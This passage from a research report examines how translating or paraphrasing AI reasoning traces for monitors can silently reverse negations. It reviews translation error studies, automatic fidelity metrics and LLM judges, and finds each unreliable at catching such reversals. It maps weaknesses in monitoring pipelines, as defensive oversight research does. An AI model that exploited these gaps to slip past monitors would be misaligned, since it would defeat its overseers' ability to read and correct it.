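The researchers read the apparent failures and found that most were correct translations. A model had translated a Chinese sentence that literally means a projector is "not clear" as "This projector is unclear." Other translations used "unwilling" for "not willing", "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied", and "rarely" for "not often". Of 49 apparent failures, 44 used an antonym or a negative prefix.

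Six models each translated the same 100 negative sentences, and a crude check flagged 49 of the 600 translations (8.2%) as failures. But 44 of those were acceptable, which leaves 5 failures (0.8%), so the check had overstated the failure rate about tenfold. The researchers don't say whether those 5 translations reversed the meaning.

The same rules flagged some affirmative English sentences as having gained a negative in Vietnamese. On one set of 100 sentences, each of the six models had exactly one such failure. A single awkward sentence or a flaw in the rules is a more likely cause than six separate random errors. The researchers didn't check these cases by hand, but doing so would be worthwhile because Hossain and colleagues left added negatives out of their count of inversions.

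Overseers who search translated traces for missing negatives will have the same problem. If "I was not able to run the tests" becomes "I was unable to run the tests", a rule that counts the word "not" will wrongly flag a reversal. It will also miss reversals that keep the negative, like the one in the student essay about self-driving cars.

### Dropping a negative by accident

The paper's main experiment suggests how a model can reverse a sentence's meaning while leaving everything else intact. A model reading a sentence represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the average difference between these numbers for 150 negative sentences and for their affirmative counterparts. They then added this average to the model's numbers while it translated an affirmative sentence, or subtracted it while the model translated a negative one.

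The translation usually had the opposite polarity and the same content. With Gemma-3-4B and the longer sentences, this happened 91% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the language and on whether the researchers added or removed a negative. A difference calculated from English sentences also worked on the other languages. The model seems to store polarity partly apart from the rest of the meaning, so a fault could reverse a sentence's polarity without leaving any other sign of damage.

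As a control, the researchers disturbed the models' numbers by the same amount in random directions. This typically added no negatives, but with some models it removed them from up to 8% of short sentences. If accidental errors behave like random disturbances, translators should drop negatives more often than they add them. Nobody has confirmed this for ordinary translation errors, which may have different causes.

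Even if dropped negatives are the more common error, they won't always cause false alarms. For example, dropping the "not" from "The user has not approved the transfer" makes an unauthorised transfer look authorised.

### What the human check covered

Nguyen and colleagues checked the model judge by having three people review its verdicts on 1,728 translations of the longer sentences. Its verdicts matched theirs 93.7% of the time. It accepted 106 translations that they rejected (false positives) and rejected 3 that they accepted (false negatives).

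Those 1,728 cases all came from the experiment in which the researchers deliberately tried to reverse Gemma-3-4B's output, not from ordinary translation. An attempt counted as a clean reversal only if it flipped the polarity and changed nothing else in the content. A false positive could therefore be a case where the polarity hadn't changed, or one where other content had changed too.

Agreement is also high largely because most of the translation attempts succeeded. Judging by the precision figures for each language, people rejected only about 200 translations, and the judge accepted roughly half of those. Such a judge could miss many reversals, although its errors may come from failing to spot changed content, which is harder than deciding whether a clause is negative.

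The rules for the short sentences were too strict, whereas the model judge was too lenient. In 800 cases from the same experiment, the rules rejected 27 reversals that people accepted and accepted only one that people rejected. Neither result can correct the 97% and 93% figures, because the human reviewers didn't assess the ordinary translations behind them.

### Expert counts for larger models

Overseers who can choose a translator would probably pick something more capable than a 12-billion-parameter model. The closest thing to an expert count of critical errors by such models is a study of Ancient Greek, *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 20 passages of about 215 words each, by the physician Galen, into English. At least two specialists marked the errors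 in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then met to settle their disagreements.

Half of the passages came from a work explaining Galen's theory of bodily qualities, and half from a collection of drug recipes. Dividing the passage lengths by the number of critical errors gives a rough estimate of how often a reader would encounter one.

| Text | Translations | Critical errors | Greek words per critical error |
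|---|---|---|---|
| Medical theory | 30 | 5 | About 1,300 |
| Drug recipes, without the three hardest passages | 21 | 8 | About 560 |
| Drug recipes, all passages | 30 | 57 | About 110 |

GPT-5 made four of the five critical errors in translating the theoretical work, and Claude made none. But the models may have learned from the two existing English translations of that work. The recipes had no published English translation, so the results on them are better evidence of how these models handle unfamiliar text.

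Most of the critical errors in the recipes involved rare technical terms. Mineral compounds accounted for 20 of the 57 and plant names for 15. In the two worst passages, over 40% of the vocabulary was rare or absent in a large collection of Greek texts, compared with less than 24% in every other passage. Some of the terms puzzle human scholars too, but the models mistranslated many that have a well-established English equivalent.

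Zainaldin and colleagues didn't count reversed negatives separately. Under their categories, a reversed negative would count as a mistranslation, as would many other errors. So the experts found at most five critical reversals, and possibly none, in about 6,450 words of the theoretical work.

The result for rare terms may matter more to overseers than the result for theory. A coding model's trace can be full of internal project names, abbreviations and words it uses in its own way. If a translator guesses at these as the models guessed at Galen's ingredients, it could replace the name of a safety check with the name of something harmless. The monitor could then reach the same wrong verdict as if the translator had dropped a negative.

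Even an expert count of critical errors depends on who does the counting. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how well human annotators agreed on errors in translations from English to German and from Chinese to English. Agreement on which errors were major and roughly where they occurred was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. If two annotators each marked 100 major errors, about 45 would match. Agreement on which passages were free of errors was even lower, at 0.10. The Greek specialists discussed each case until they reached a consensus, but a different team might have reached a different one.

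The three models in the Greek study date from 2025. Published expert counts of critical errors are hard to find for the newest models, and counts of reversed meaning are even harder to find. Newer models probably make fewer errors, but overseers would be guessing at how many fewer.

### Errors in translated exam questions

Another recent study shows how common translation errors of any kind can be, even with a good commercial system. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, studied test questions that DeepL had translated from English into other European languages. They used GPT-5.2 and other models to mark the errors, then compared how well eight language models answered each question in English and in translation.

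GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translated cases. When a translation contained an error, the models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly, depending on which model had marked the errors. This comparison controls for whether they could answer the original English question.

Some of the errors changed the meaning without involving a negation. In a French question about morality, "Wrong" became *Faux*, which means "false", so a moral judgement turned into a factual one. A Danish question asked about a shorter time instead of a shorter distance, and a Slovenian maths problem changed feet to metres. In each case, a model that had solved the English question failed on the translation.

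The 63% counts any error, including awkward phrasing, in questions that often run to several sentences, so it can't serve as an estimate of reversals. Most of the errors also did little harm, since an error lowered the models' accuracy by only 6 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5.2's error counts are also unreliable, since it found only 44% of the errors that professional translators had identified in 225 items. The translators' labels had categories for mistranslation and omission but none for polarity, so they don't give a reversal rate either.

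### Why 5.7% is not an error rate

The training data for WMT's 2022 task on critical errors contains 155,511 English sentences with German translations, of which 8,937 (5.7%) are labeled "BAD". This looks like the figure overseers need. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), which trains language models to detect such errors, describes the imbalance between good and bad translations as reflecting real-world conditions.

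But WMT produced most of the bad translations in its 2022 data with SMAUG, a program that damages correct translations on purpose. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of errors in translated manuals for farm machinery, SMAUG plants errors in numbers, names and negation, among other things. The share of bad translations therefore depends on how many errors the organisers chose to plant or keep.

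The data for other languages fits this explanation. In WMT's smaller development sets, errors made up 5.50% of the German translations and 5.48% of the Portuguese ones. A program applying the same procedure to both languages could easily produce such similar rates, but a translation system would be unlikely to.

The share is quite different in other data for the same task and language pair. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) reports that about 28% of the English–German training set in WMT's 2021 data counted as errors. The paper's own dataset contains equal numbers of good and bad translations by design, so its share of bad translations can't be used to estimate how often German translations contain a critical error. The 5.7% deserves the same caution.

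Of these figures, only the 28% comes from people judging a translation system's own mistakes. It covers every category of critical error in Wikipedia comments that an older system translated, so it would be a poor estimate of how often a current model reverses a statement.

### What range to assume

For short, clear sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, the evidence is consistent with a small open model reversing the main clause in almost 0% to 7% of translations into English, and in at most 3% of translations from English. The hand-checked Chinese sentences suggest a rate under 1%, though they were shorter and simpler than anything a monitor is likely to read. A more capable model should do better, and the Greek study is at least consistent with that. Overseers without their own measurements could plan for 1% and check whether their monitoring would still work at 7%, since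 reversals accumulate over a long trace even at a low rate.

The range shouldn't be applied to other languages. In the older systems, Turkish had over six times the error rate of Finnish, and there is no comparable recent test for Turkish, Swahili or many others. The newer study's averages across languages could also hide a language that did worse than the rest.

Long reasoning differs from these test sentences in several ways, most of which should make inversions more common. One is that negatives are probably more frequent. Hossain and colleagues found them in 10% to 20% of sentences in the news test sets, compared with 27% to 30% in transcripts of conversation. The rate in a trace with objections to its own earlier steps is likely to be closer to that of conversation.

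Reasoning traces also contain the kinds of negatives that the newest test left out. "I don't think the user wants this" usually means that the user doesn't want it, even though "not" grammatically belongs to "think". Models often write sentences like this, and a translator has to decide where to put the negative in a language that may handle such verbs differently. "Never" and "nothing" also matter, as in "I never opened the answer file".

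Some negatives are ambiguous even before translation. "I should not edit the test and the settings" could forbid editing either one, or only editing both together. Hossain and colleagues point out that English allows both readings, but the equivalent wording in Russian and Italian allows only the first. A translator has to choose a reading, and a literal translation may turn a ban on editing both together into a ban on editing either one.

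Model reasoning also includes questions that the model then answers. In English, answering "Didn't I run that test already?" with "no" means that the test hasn't been run. In Japanese, the usual word for "yes" can mean the same thing, because it confirms the negative. A translator that handled the question and answer separately could translate every word correctly and still reverse the answer.

Translating a longer text could make reversals more or less likely. A translator given the whole trace can use the surrounding sentences to work out what an unclear one means. The models in the October test couldn't do this because they were given one sentence at a time. If a trace contains three statements that the tests are off limits, a mistake in translating one of them will stand out. But a long text also gives the translator more opportunities to skip a clause or smooth over an apparent contradiction,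 such as one that appears because the model changed its conclusion halfway through.

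## Checking a rewrite with automatic similarity and quality scores

A translator might reverse the meaning of one sentence in a hundred, and few overseers can afford to have a bilingual reader check every trace for such errors. Automatic scores cost almost nothing to run, and translation researchers have used them for over twenty years to compare systems. Overseers could use them as fidelity metrics, scores meant to show how much of the original meaning a rewrite keeps. To help against silent inversion, a score has to drop when a rewriter reverses the meaning of a sentence and stay high when the rewriter only changes the wording.

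### How the scores work

Most scores were designed to compare a machine's translation with a reference, which is a translation of the same text by a person.

| What the score uses | Examples | Needs a human reference? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words or strings of characters | BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | Yes |
| Similarity of word representations | BERTScore | Yes |
| Human ratings it has learned to predict | COMET-22, MetricX-23 | Yes |
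| The same, from the source and translation alone | CometKiwi, MetricX-23-QE | No |

BLEU measures how many of the translation's words and short phrases also appear in the reference, and penalizes translations that are too short. ROUGE, which is more common for summaries, usually measures how much of the reference appears in the text being scored. chrF compares strings of characters, so a word with a different ending still gets partial credit.

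BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text and averages the similarities.

Developers train the other scores on translations that people have rated. COMET-22 predicts the rating from the source, the translation and a reference. CometKiwi does the same without the reference, which makes it a form of quality estimation. xCOMET works with or without a reference and marks where it finds errors.

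Reasoning traces don't come with human-written reference rewrites to score against. Overseers can score a paraphrase against the original trace because both are in the same language. For a translation, they can use only quality estimation, which needs no reference, unless they pay someone to translate a sample of traces.

### When dropping "not" scores higher

Suppose a trace contains the sentence "the agent should not delete the log before the audit". One rewriter drops the "not". Another writes "the agent must keep the log until the audit is over", which is slightly stronger than the original, but the monitor can still learn from it that the log must be kept.

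The simplest overlap score counts the words that the two texts share. Precision is the share of the rewrite's words that appear in the original, recall is the share of the original's words that appear in the rewrite, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the original + words in the rewrite)

The original has 10 words. The faithful rewrite shares six of them: "agent", "log", "audit" and three uses of "the".

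| | "Not" dropped | Faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the rewrite | 9 | 11 |
| Shared words | 9 | 6 |
| Precision | 9/9 = 1.00 | 6/11 ≈ 0.55 |
| Recall | 9/10 = 0.90 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 18/19 ≈ 0.95 | 12/21 ≈ 0.57 |

Any pass mark low enough to accept the faithful rewrite would also accept the reversed one. The gap between their scores widens when we count pairs of adjacent words, which BLEU counts along with single words and longer sequences. The reversed sentence shares 7 pairs with the original and scores 14/17 (0.82), while the faithful one shares 3 and scores 6/19 (0.32).

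Counting single words also ignores their order. "The user overruled the agent" and "the agent overruled the user" have an F1 of exactly 1.

Overlap is an especially poor measure for overseers who paraphrase to remove hidden signals. They want the wording to change, but the score falls as it changes.

Weighting some words more than others doesn't necessarily help. METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms, gives less weight to common grammatical words. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) describes an Arabic tweet that ended "may God not forgive you", which Twitter translated as "may God forgive you". METEOR gave this translation 0.91 and a correct one 0.99.

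### Opposites look alike

BERTScore should do better with synonyms, because "keep" and "retain" have similar representations. But "best" and "worst" also have similar representations, since people use them in the same kinds of sentence.

Saadany and Orăsan tested whether automatic scores detect changes in meaning, using 100 restaurant reviews. They changed one word in each review, either harmlessly or so that the opinion was reversed. The average BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore results for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points out of 100. All three scores fell much further when the researchers turned the reviews into nonsense. The scores could therefore detect garbled text, which a reader would notice anyway, but not fluent reversals.

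Four of their examples show why it is hard to choose a pass mark:

| Change from the reference | Meaning | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thin crusted pizza" → "thin layer pizza" | Kept | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| "pizza is the best" → "pizza is the worst" | Reversed | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| "amount of happiness" → "amount of anger" | Reversed | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| "Sweetie like clouds" → "My love is like clouds" | Kept | 0.65 | 0.52 |

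The first two rows are versions of the same review, and BERTScore ranks them correctly. But to accept the harmless change in the last row, the pass mark would have to be 0.52 or lower, and both reversals would then pass easily. BERTScore did better on average with real tweets translated from English, where its scores fell steadily as the translations distorted more of the sentiment. With tweets translated from Arabic and Spanish, scores for acceptable and damaging translations differed by only 7 or 8 points.

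### Scores trained on human ratings

A trained score could in principle penalize a missing "not" more than a missing "the", but early results were mixed. Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* that most scores handled negation and reversed sentiment poorly in a 2021 WMT test.

Alves and colleagues built a test with SMAUG, the program that later inserted errors into WMT's translations. The test included 98 translations from Spanish and Portuguese into English in which the program had added or removed a negative. They checked whether each score ranked a good translation above the reversed one. BLEU, chrF and the similarity scores mostly got the order wrong. The trained scores already in use did better than chance, and several new quality estimation scores did very well.

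The test's design favored quality estimation. Each bad translation was the reference with a small change, while the good one was translated separately and worded differently. Scores based on similarity to the reference therefore tended to favor the reversed version, as with the audit log. Quality estimation uses only the source, so similarity to the reference couldn't affect its scores. The result is encouraging for overseers, who don't have a reference, but 98 sentences is a small sample.

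Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, report a much larger test. Their dataset, ACES, has 36,476 examples covering 68 types of error and 146 language pairs. Each example contains a good translation and an incorrect one. They tested 47 scores from WMT's 2022 and 2023 competitions and measured how well each one ranked the pairs:

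τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) ÷ all pairs

A tie counts as wrong. The share of pairs ranked correctly is (τ + 1)/2. The table shows this share, which is easier to interpret than τ, for some of the 2023 scores.

| Score | Uses a reference? | Antonyms and other real-world knowledge | Wrong numbers, names and similar errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | No | 38% | 44% | 44% |
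| BLEU | Yes | 12% | 29% | 71% |
| chrF | Yes | 35% | 43% | 89% |
| BERTScore | Yes | 52% | 47% | 88% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 69% | 56% | 91% |
| MetricX-23 | Yes | 88% | 83% | 78% |
| CometKiwi | No | 79% | 73% | 96% |
| CometKiwi-XXL | No | 84% | 77% | 91% |
| xCOMET-QE-Ensemble | No | 81% | 78% | 88% |
| MetricX-23-QE | No | 83% | 80% | 84% |

ACES has no category for negation. The closest is antonyms, which the main results combine with other tests of real-world knowledge. One such test is whether "died" is a better translation than "was attacked" when the source says a man was murdered. The first column of results is therefore only a rough guide to how the scores handle reversed meaning.

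With that caveat, the best trained scores are clearly better than overlap, but without a reference they still rank about one pair in six wrongly in that column. Moghe and colleagues also found that most scores make little use of the source sentence. This is a serious weakness for overseers, who can compare a translation only with the original trace.

### Ranking two versions and judging one

Most of these tests measure whether a score ranks the correct version of a sentence above the incorrect one:

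score of correct version of sentence *i* > score of incorrect version of sentence *i*

An overseer usually has only one rewrite of each sentence and doesn't know whether it is correct. To accept or reject it, the overseer needs a threshold that works across different sentences. A perfect one exists only if:

lowest score of any faithful rewrite > highest score of any reversed rewrite

Finding a useful threshold is much harder than ranking pairs correctly. A score can rank every pair correctly and still have no threshold that separates good translations from bad ones, because some sentences score low however well they are translated. An accurate but unusual translation can score below one that reverses the meaning of a common phrase.

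Even if a score can identify the best of five translations of a sentence, a threshold is still necessary, because all five may have dropped the same negation.

Moghe and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of good and incorrect translations, as a multiple of the range covered by the middle half of ordinary scores. For the group that includes antonyms, the average gap was only 0.05 with COMET-20 and 0.06 with BLEURT-20, two older trained scores. For text left untranslated, the gaps were 1.5 and 1.7. Ordinary differences between sentences would easily hide a gap of 0.05, even though COMET-20 had ranked about 63% of the pairs in the antonym group correctly in the 2022 test.

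### What a threshold would cost

Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, tested thresholds directly. They took translations from WMT's 2023 competition in which people had marked the errors, and tried every possible cut-off for several scores. At each one, they compared two rates:

true positive rate = flawed translations flagged ÷ all flawed translations

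false positive rate = clean translations flagged ÷ all clean translations

Plotting one against the other gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures how well the score separates the two groups. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed translation scores worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

CometKiwi had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.79 for three systems translating Chinese into English, and MetricX-23-QE had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81 for the same systems. For GPT-4 translating English into German, CometKiwi's AUC was 0.72. The AUC tended to be lower for better translation systems. Overseers will want a good translator, so they should expect AUCs towards the lower end.

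These figures cover all kinds of errors. The results were similar when Garland and Berger ignored minor errors, but they did not test reversals separately.

The AUC can give a rough estimate of the work involved. This estimate assumes that the scores of clean and flawed translations form two bell curves of equal width, and that a score separates reversed sentences from clean ones as well as it separates flawed sentences in general. Suppose there are 1,000 translated sentences, 10 of them reversed, and the threshold is set to catch 8 of those 10.

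| AUC | Faithful sentences flagged | Share of flagged sentences that are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | About 340 of 990 | 2.3% |
| 0.72 | About 510 of 990 | 1.5% |

Someone would have to check between a third and a half of the trace, and two reversals would still be missed. That might be acceptable for a short trace in a serious investigation, but not for routine monitoring. These numbers are approximate because the bell curves are a simplification.

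The threshold may also need resetting whenever the translator changes, because one chosen for the old translator could be too lenient for the new one. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) turned BLEURT's scores into pass or fail verdicts for three translation systems and found that the error rates depended on which system had produced the text.

Overseers also can't choose a threshold just by looking at the scale. Moghe (2024), in *Segment-level Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics*, points out that many trained scores have no defined range, so it is hard to know what a score of 63 means. Moghe also found a negligible correlation between the scores and how well another program performed a task using the translated text. A monitor is also a program that uses translated text, although monitoring was not one of the tasks Moghe described.

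### When only part of a sentence is missing

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M2PO*, give reason for caution about using CometKiwi-XXL to find missing words, even though the metric ranked 91% of omission pairs correctly in the ACES results. They used HalOmi, a dataset in which people labelled omissions and invented content in real machine translations. HalOmi covers 18 translation directions, according to *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026).

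Wang and colleagues measured how closely scores followed the human labels, with and without the translations that had lost only part of their content.

| Score | Correlation without partial omissions | With partial omissions |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XXL | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Share of the content kept, as judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The researchers conclude that quality estimation is poor at detecting partial errors. Part of the drop, however, occurs because any score looks better when the intermediate cases are left out and only complete translations and severe failures remain. The Gemini score fell by 8 points for the same change, so perhaps 3 or 4 of the 11 or 12 points that the quality estimation scores lost reflect a weakness specific to them.

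On average, CometKiwi-XXL still ranked the translations correctly, with scores of 64 for those with no omission, 36 for partial omissions and 9 for full ones. But it could badly misrank individual translations. A German notice asked people to recycle only completely empty containers. One translation began "Please submit emptied containers", losing both "only" and "completely", and scored 69. Another kept "only" but scored 45. xCOMET-XXL scored the second translation higher, but by just 2 points.

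If a trace says "I may only delete temporary files", the word "only" limits the model's permission. A missing "not" is a smaller omission than most that people would label as partial. HalOmi's labels don't distinguish omissions that reverse the meaning from those that lose a detail.

### How far the newest scores have improved

On the ACES group that includes antonyms, COMET-20 ranked 63% of pairs correctly, while MetricX-23-QE, which doesn't need a reference translation, ranked 83% correctly. The comparison is slightly uneven because even metrics that hadn't changed gave different results on about 7% of the examples in the 2022 and 2023 runs.

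Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023), in *ACES*, found that the change in performance between the 2022 and 2023 versions of the same scores varied widely, and that no score was best overall. For example, the much larger CometKiwi-XXL was 5 points more accurate than CometKiwi on the antonym group but 5 points less accurate on omissions.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of individual passages in 16 language pairs. Surprisingly, three older scores that rely on a reference translation, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, matched the human ratings more closely than newer trained scores did. The competition's organisers could not fully explain this. They had deliberately chosen harder and longer passages than in earlier years, and a wider range of languages.

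This result is not a good reason to adopt chrF for monitoring. The competition rewarded agreement with ratings of overall quality, and a score can agree well with those while missing reversals. Under one of the two rating methods WMT used, a translation loses 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, so a translation that reverses a permission could get the same rating as one with five awkward phrases. Even if a score predicted these ratings perfectly, an overseer could not use it to decide which of the two translations to reject.

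Scores that mark the position of errors could avoid this problem by letting an overseer check just the marked words, but in practice they miss too many errors. Thellmann and colleagues also compared xCOMET-XXL with the professional translators who had checked their exam questions. xCOMET-XXL found 32% of the errors the translators had marked, and its F1 was 0.28. Together, these figures imply that only about a quarter of its marks matched one of theirs. GPT-5.2, a general language model, reached an F1 of 0.55.

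*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (August 2026) planted errors in translations and checked whether automatic scores fell. Every metric distinguished real translations from unrelated or scrambled ones, and nearly all tolerated harmless variations. But they were weak at detecting wrong tenses, and none reliably detected every type of error. In a reasoning trace, a change of tense can turn "I will delete the log if the user agrees" into a statement that the model has already deleted it.

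Researchers who study negation still don't trust these scores to detect it. Nguyen and colleagues used COMET and CometKiwi only to measure overall quality, because earlier work had reported that such scores don't reliably distinguish affirmative sentences from negated ones.

### What remains untested on reasoning traces

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of these scores can detect reversed statements in rewritten model reasoning. ACES is mostly based on Wikipedia text, and the other tests used reviews, tweets, news and similar material. None of them shows how a score handles reasoning in which a model proposes an action, rejects it and then reconsiders.

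A single serious error probably affects these scores less in a longer trace. If a rewrite of a 1,000-word trace drops one "not" and changes nothing else, its word-overlap F1 is 1,998/1,999, or about 0.9995. Trained scores don't count words this way, but one that gives a single number for a long passage also combines the reversed sentence with many accurate ones.

Overseers could avoid this by scoring one sentence at a time and looking at the lowest scores instead of the average. They would first have to match each sentence in the rewrite to the original, which is difficult if the rewriter merged or reordered sentences. They would also lose context. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which compared automatic scores with human judgements, found that the scores couldn't take a whole paragraph into account. In one case, a literal translation scored well even though it made little sense to a reader who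 didn't know the text was about a purse. A translated trace has the same problem when "it" refers to a file named three sentences earlier.

The same comparison found that the scores don't always reflect which words in a sentence matter most. A human reader who knew the monitor's question would see that "not" is the most important word in "I have not touched the grading script". CometKiwi and xCOMET receive the original and the rewrite, but not the monitor's question.

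Automatic scores are still useful for finding scrambled passages and translations of the wrong text. They can also help to choose between translators, which is how Barua and colleagues used them before translating their training traces. A very low score gives overseers a reason to inspect a passage, but a high score is much less informative, because a fluent translation that reverses the meaning of one sentence can also score high.

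## Checking a rewrite with a language model as judge

A language model judge compares the original with the rewrite and labels the meaning as kept or changed. Unlike CometKiwi, it can take instructions, so overseers can tell it what the monitor checks for and ask whether the rewrite changed that information. It costs more than an automatic score but far less than a bilingual reader, and it needs no human reference translation.

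### What to ask the judge

If overseers ask only whether a rewrite is faithful, the judge has to decide for itself which changes matter. Anwar and colleagues, whose judge passed 97% of light paraphrases and 84% of heavy ones, didn't ask it about reversed statements. For a reasoning trace, overseers could ask three questions about each sentence:

- Polarity: does the rewrite affirm and deny the same things as the original?
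- Numbers: does every figure, date and unit have the same value?
- Commitment: is the rewrite as certain as the original, and does it keep the difference between considering an act and deciding on it?

The judge answers "kept", "changed" or "uncertain" to each question, and a single "changed" is enough to flag the sentence.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used a similar setup to grade models' answers to negated questions. GPT-5.6 Luna judged each criterion in a separate call so that one verdict couldn't influence the next. Its verdicts closely matched the majority view of three people.

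Overseers can also use several judges. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of translations from Pali, three models judged whether each translation contained an error and, if so, whether it was major. Major errors included reversing polarity and attributing an action to the wrong person. An error counted only if at least two judges found it, and the judges didn't know which model had produced the translation.

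Commitment needs its own question because judges tend to overlook it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to scientific claims and had seven models grade whether each claim went beyond its evidence. When an edit changed only the format, register or word order, the judges gave the same verdict 94.5% of the time. But when an edit made the claim overreach, as confirmed by human annotators, they changed their verdict only 32% of the time. They detected a stronger quantifier in 45% of cases and a missing hedge in only 21%. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of all the changes that mattered. These judges graded claims against evidence, which is harder than comparing two versions of a sentence.

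Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had two judges compare two versions of short product reviews. Klein then took edited reviews that both judges had accepted, planted errors in them, and asked the judges again. The ranges below cover two sets of reviews, with 50 planted errors of each kind per set.

| Planted change | Accepted by Qwen3.8-27B | Accepted by gpt-oss-120b | Accepted by both |
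|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 8–16% | 12–14% | 6–8% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 58–68% | 16–18% |
| Minor fact changed | 76–96% | 88–90% | 70–88% |

Each judge caught most of the reversals, and those that both missed usually changed one point in a mixed review, not the overall opinion. Although the judges were explicitly asked about the strength of the opinion, gpt-oss-120b accepted most changes in strength. The last row is less of a failure than it looks, because Klein's rules allowed minor changes. Overseers would need stricter rules for a trace, where a minor fact could be which of two databases the model deleted.

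### The same judge on two sets of errors

How well a judge seems to work depends heavily on the errors used to test it. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa tested whether language models could detect critical errors in English-to-German translations. The judge received an English sentence and its translation, and answered with one word meaning "error" or "no error".

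They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of bad translations the judge flagged and FN the number it missed. FP is the number of good translations it flagged and TN the number it passed. An MCC of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every answer was wrong. The MCC is more informative than accuracy when errors are rare, because a judge that guesses "no error" nearly every time can be very accurate but still has an MCC near 0.

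With no examples in its prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.95 on SynCED-EnDe 2025 and 0.33 on the WMT 2021 data. The best score on WMT 2021 was only 0.51, from GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 170,000 labelled translations.

The two test sets contain different kinds of error. Chopra and colleagues had built *SynCED-EnDe 2025* by translating sentences with DeepL and having GPT-4o plant one error in half of the translations. Models rechecked the labels three times, and people then verified those in the test set. The errors in WMT 2021 are a translation system's own mistakes, and three people voted on each label.

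A planted error is a deliberate change to a good translation, so it tends to stand out. Real mistakes can be subtler, such as a phrase that slightly shifts the meaning, and their labels are easier to dispute. The WMT translators often disagreed about which errors were critical, so even a judge that understood every sentence would lose points wherever it disagreed with the majority. Nobody has measured how much of the gap comes from subtle errors and how much from disputed labels.

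Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 on the same set, so GPT-4o's score can't be mainly due to its having inserted the errors itself, though that might also have made them easier for it to detect.

Chopra and colleagues attribute the MCC of 0.95 on the 2025 set partly to its equal numbers of good and bad translations, but their own figures suggest that this balance mattered little. If 28% of the WMT 2021 test translations were bad, as in the training data, the F1 scores they report for the two answers imply that GPT-4o caught about 70% of the bad translations and wrongly flagged about 33% of the good ones. A judge with those rates would have an MCC of only about 0.37 on a balanced set.

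The results on WMT 2022, where a program inserted most of the errors, fit the same pattern. Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 there, possibly because it had learned to recognize that program's errors.

Silent inversions in a translated trace would be real mistakes, so 0.33 to 0.51 is the more relevant range for these models. But a reversed negative may be easier to spot than the average WMT error, so a judge might do better on those alone. The 2025 test set includes 100 negation errors, but Chopra and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

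### A better score can mean more misses

Chopra and colleagues also wrote longer prompts for each family of models, in which they listed the WMT categories, including reversed negation and wrong numbers, and told the judge to answer "no error" if uncertain. The table shows results on WMT 2021. The last two columns were estimated from the F1 scores as before.

| Judge | MCC | Errors caught | Good translations flagged |
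|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 0.33 | 70% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, long prompt | 0.41 | 58% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, short prompt | 0.34 | 58% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, long prompt | 0.20 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 0.30 | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.51 | 70% | 17% |

The long prompt improved GPT-4o's MCC because GPT-4o raised about half as many false alarms, but the judge also caught fewer errors. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini had a similar effect. An overseer who chose the prompt with the higher MCC would get a judge that missed more errors.

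With the long prompt, GPT-OSS-120B passed about nine in ten errors, which made it nearly useless as a judge. The rule about uncertainty probably contributed, but the prompt changed several other things too. If the judge can label a sentence "uncertain", it doesn't have to pass or reject it, and overseers can send that sentence to a person.

Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested four model-written paraphrases of judging prompts, after people confirmed that the task was unchanged. The judges' verdicts were not very consistent across the versions. Overseers should try several wordings on the same sentences and count misses and false alarms separately for each wording.

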